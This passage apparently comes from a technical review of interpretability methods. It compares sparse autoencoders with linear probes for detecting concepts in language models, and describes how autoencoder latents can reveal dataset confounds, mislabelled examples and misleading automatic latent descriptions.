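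On real models, Choi and colleagues found that independent training runs of their method produced more similar directions than runs of existing autoencoders did. This makes the dictionary more reproducible, but not necessarily better for detecting a particular concept. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a direct test of detection for another new design. On 113 labelled tasks, probes on one, two or five of its latents did no better than probes on a standard autoencoder's latents, with similar sparsity and reconstruction error. The test compared only one pair of autoencoders on a small model, so other designs could still do better.

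For a named concept with enough labels, a linear probe is the better default because it takes less work and the best alternative so far is only slightly more accurate. The argument for separating concepts first is that it might help with combinations of concepts missing from the labelled data. Researchers could test this on natural text by training a French detector without any French legal documents, then testing it on those. A fair comparison would include a linear probe trained with a few such documents added. Collecting them may be easier than learning a good dictionary, but it requires knowing which combination is missing.

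### Finding concepts and confounds without labels

Dictionaries have a clearer advantage when nobody has named the concept yet. *Position* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, and attributes the autoencoders' negative results to tasks where the concept is known beforehand. A linear probe needs labels, whereas an autoencoder produces candidate concepts without them. For example, researchers could search these candidates for unexpected properties of patients' data that predict a health outcome.

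The same list can expose a probe's confounds. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best latents for separating their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. They removed this and other differences in format before training the probes described above, so the autoencoder helped produce the linear probe's excellent result. They also suggest that an autoencoder for one model can reveal problems in data intended for a probe on another, since the problems are in the texts.

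Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-generated text. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation had an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They could have discovered this with an ordinary probe, since their logistic regression also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The autoencoder is more convenient because descriptions of its latents are often already available, and it can show several patterns separately where a probe gives only their sum.

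Automatically generated descriptions of latents need checking. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone relying on that description would have dismissed a good detector as a confound.

Latents can also help find wrong labels. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one latent often responded to sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression also found many of the suspicious sentences and was about as accurate as the latent on the whole sample, but on the sentences with disputed labels, the latent matched the majority vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. A likely reason is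 that the wrong labels had influenced every weight of the logistic regression, whereas the autoencoder had learned the latent's weights without any labels.
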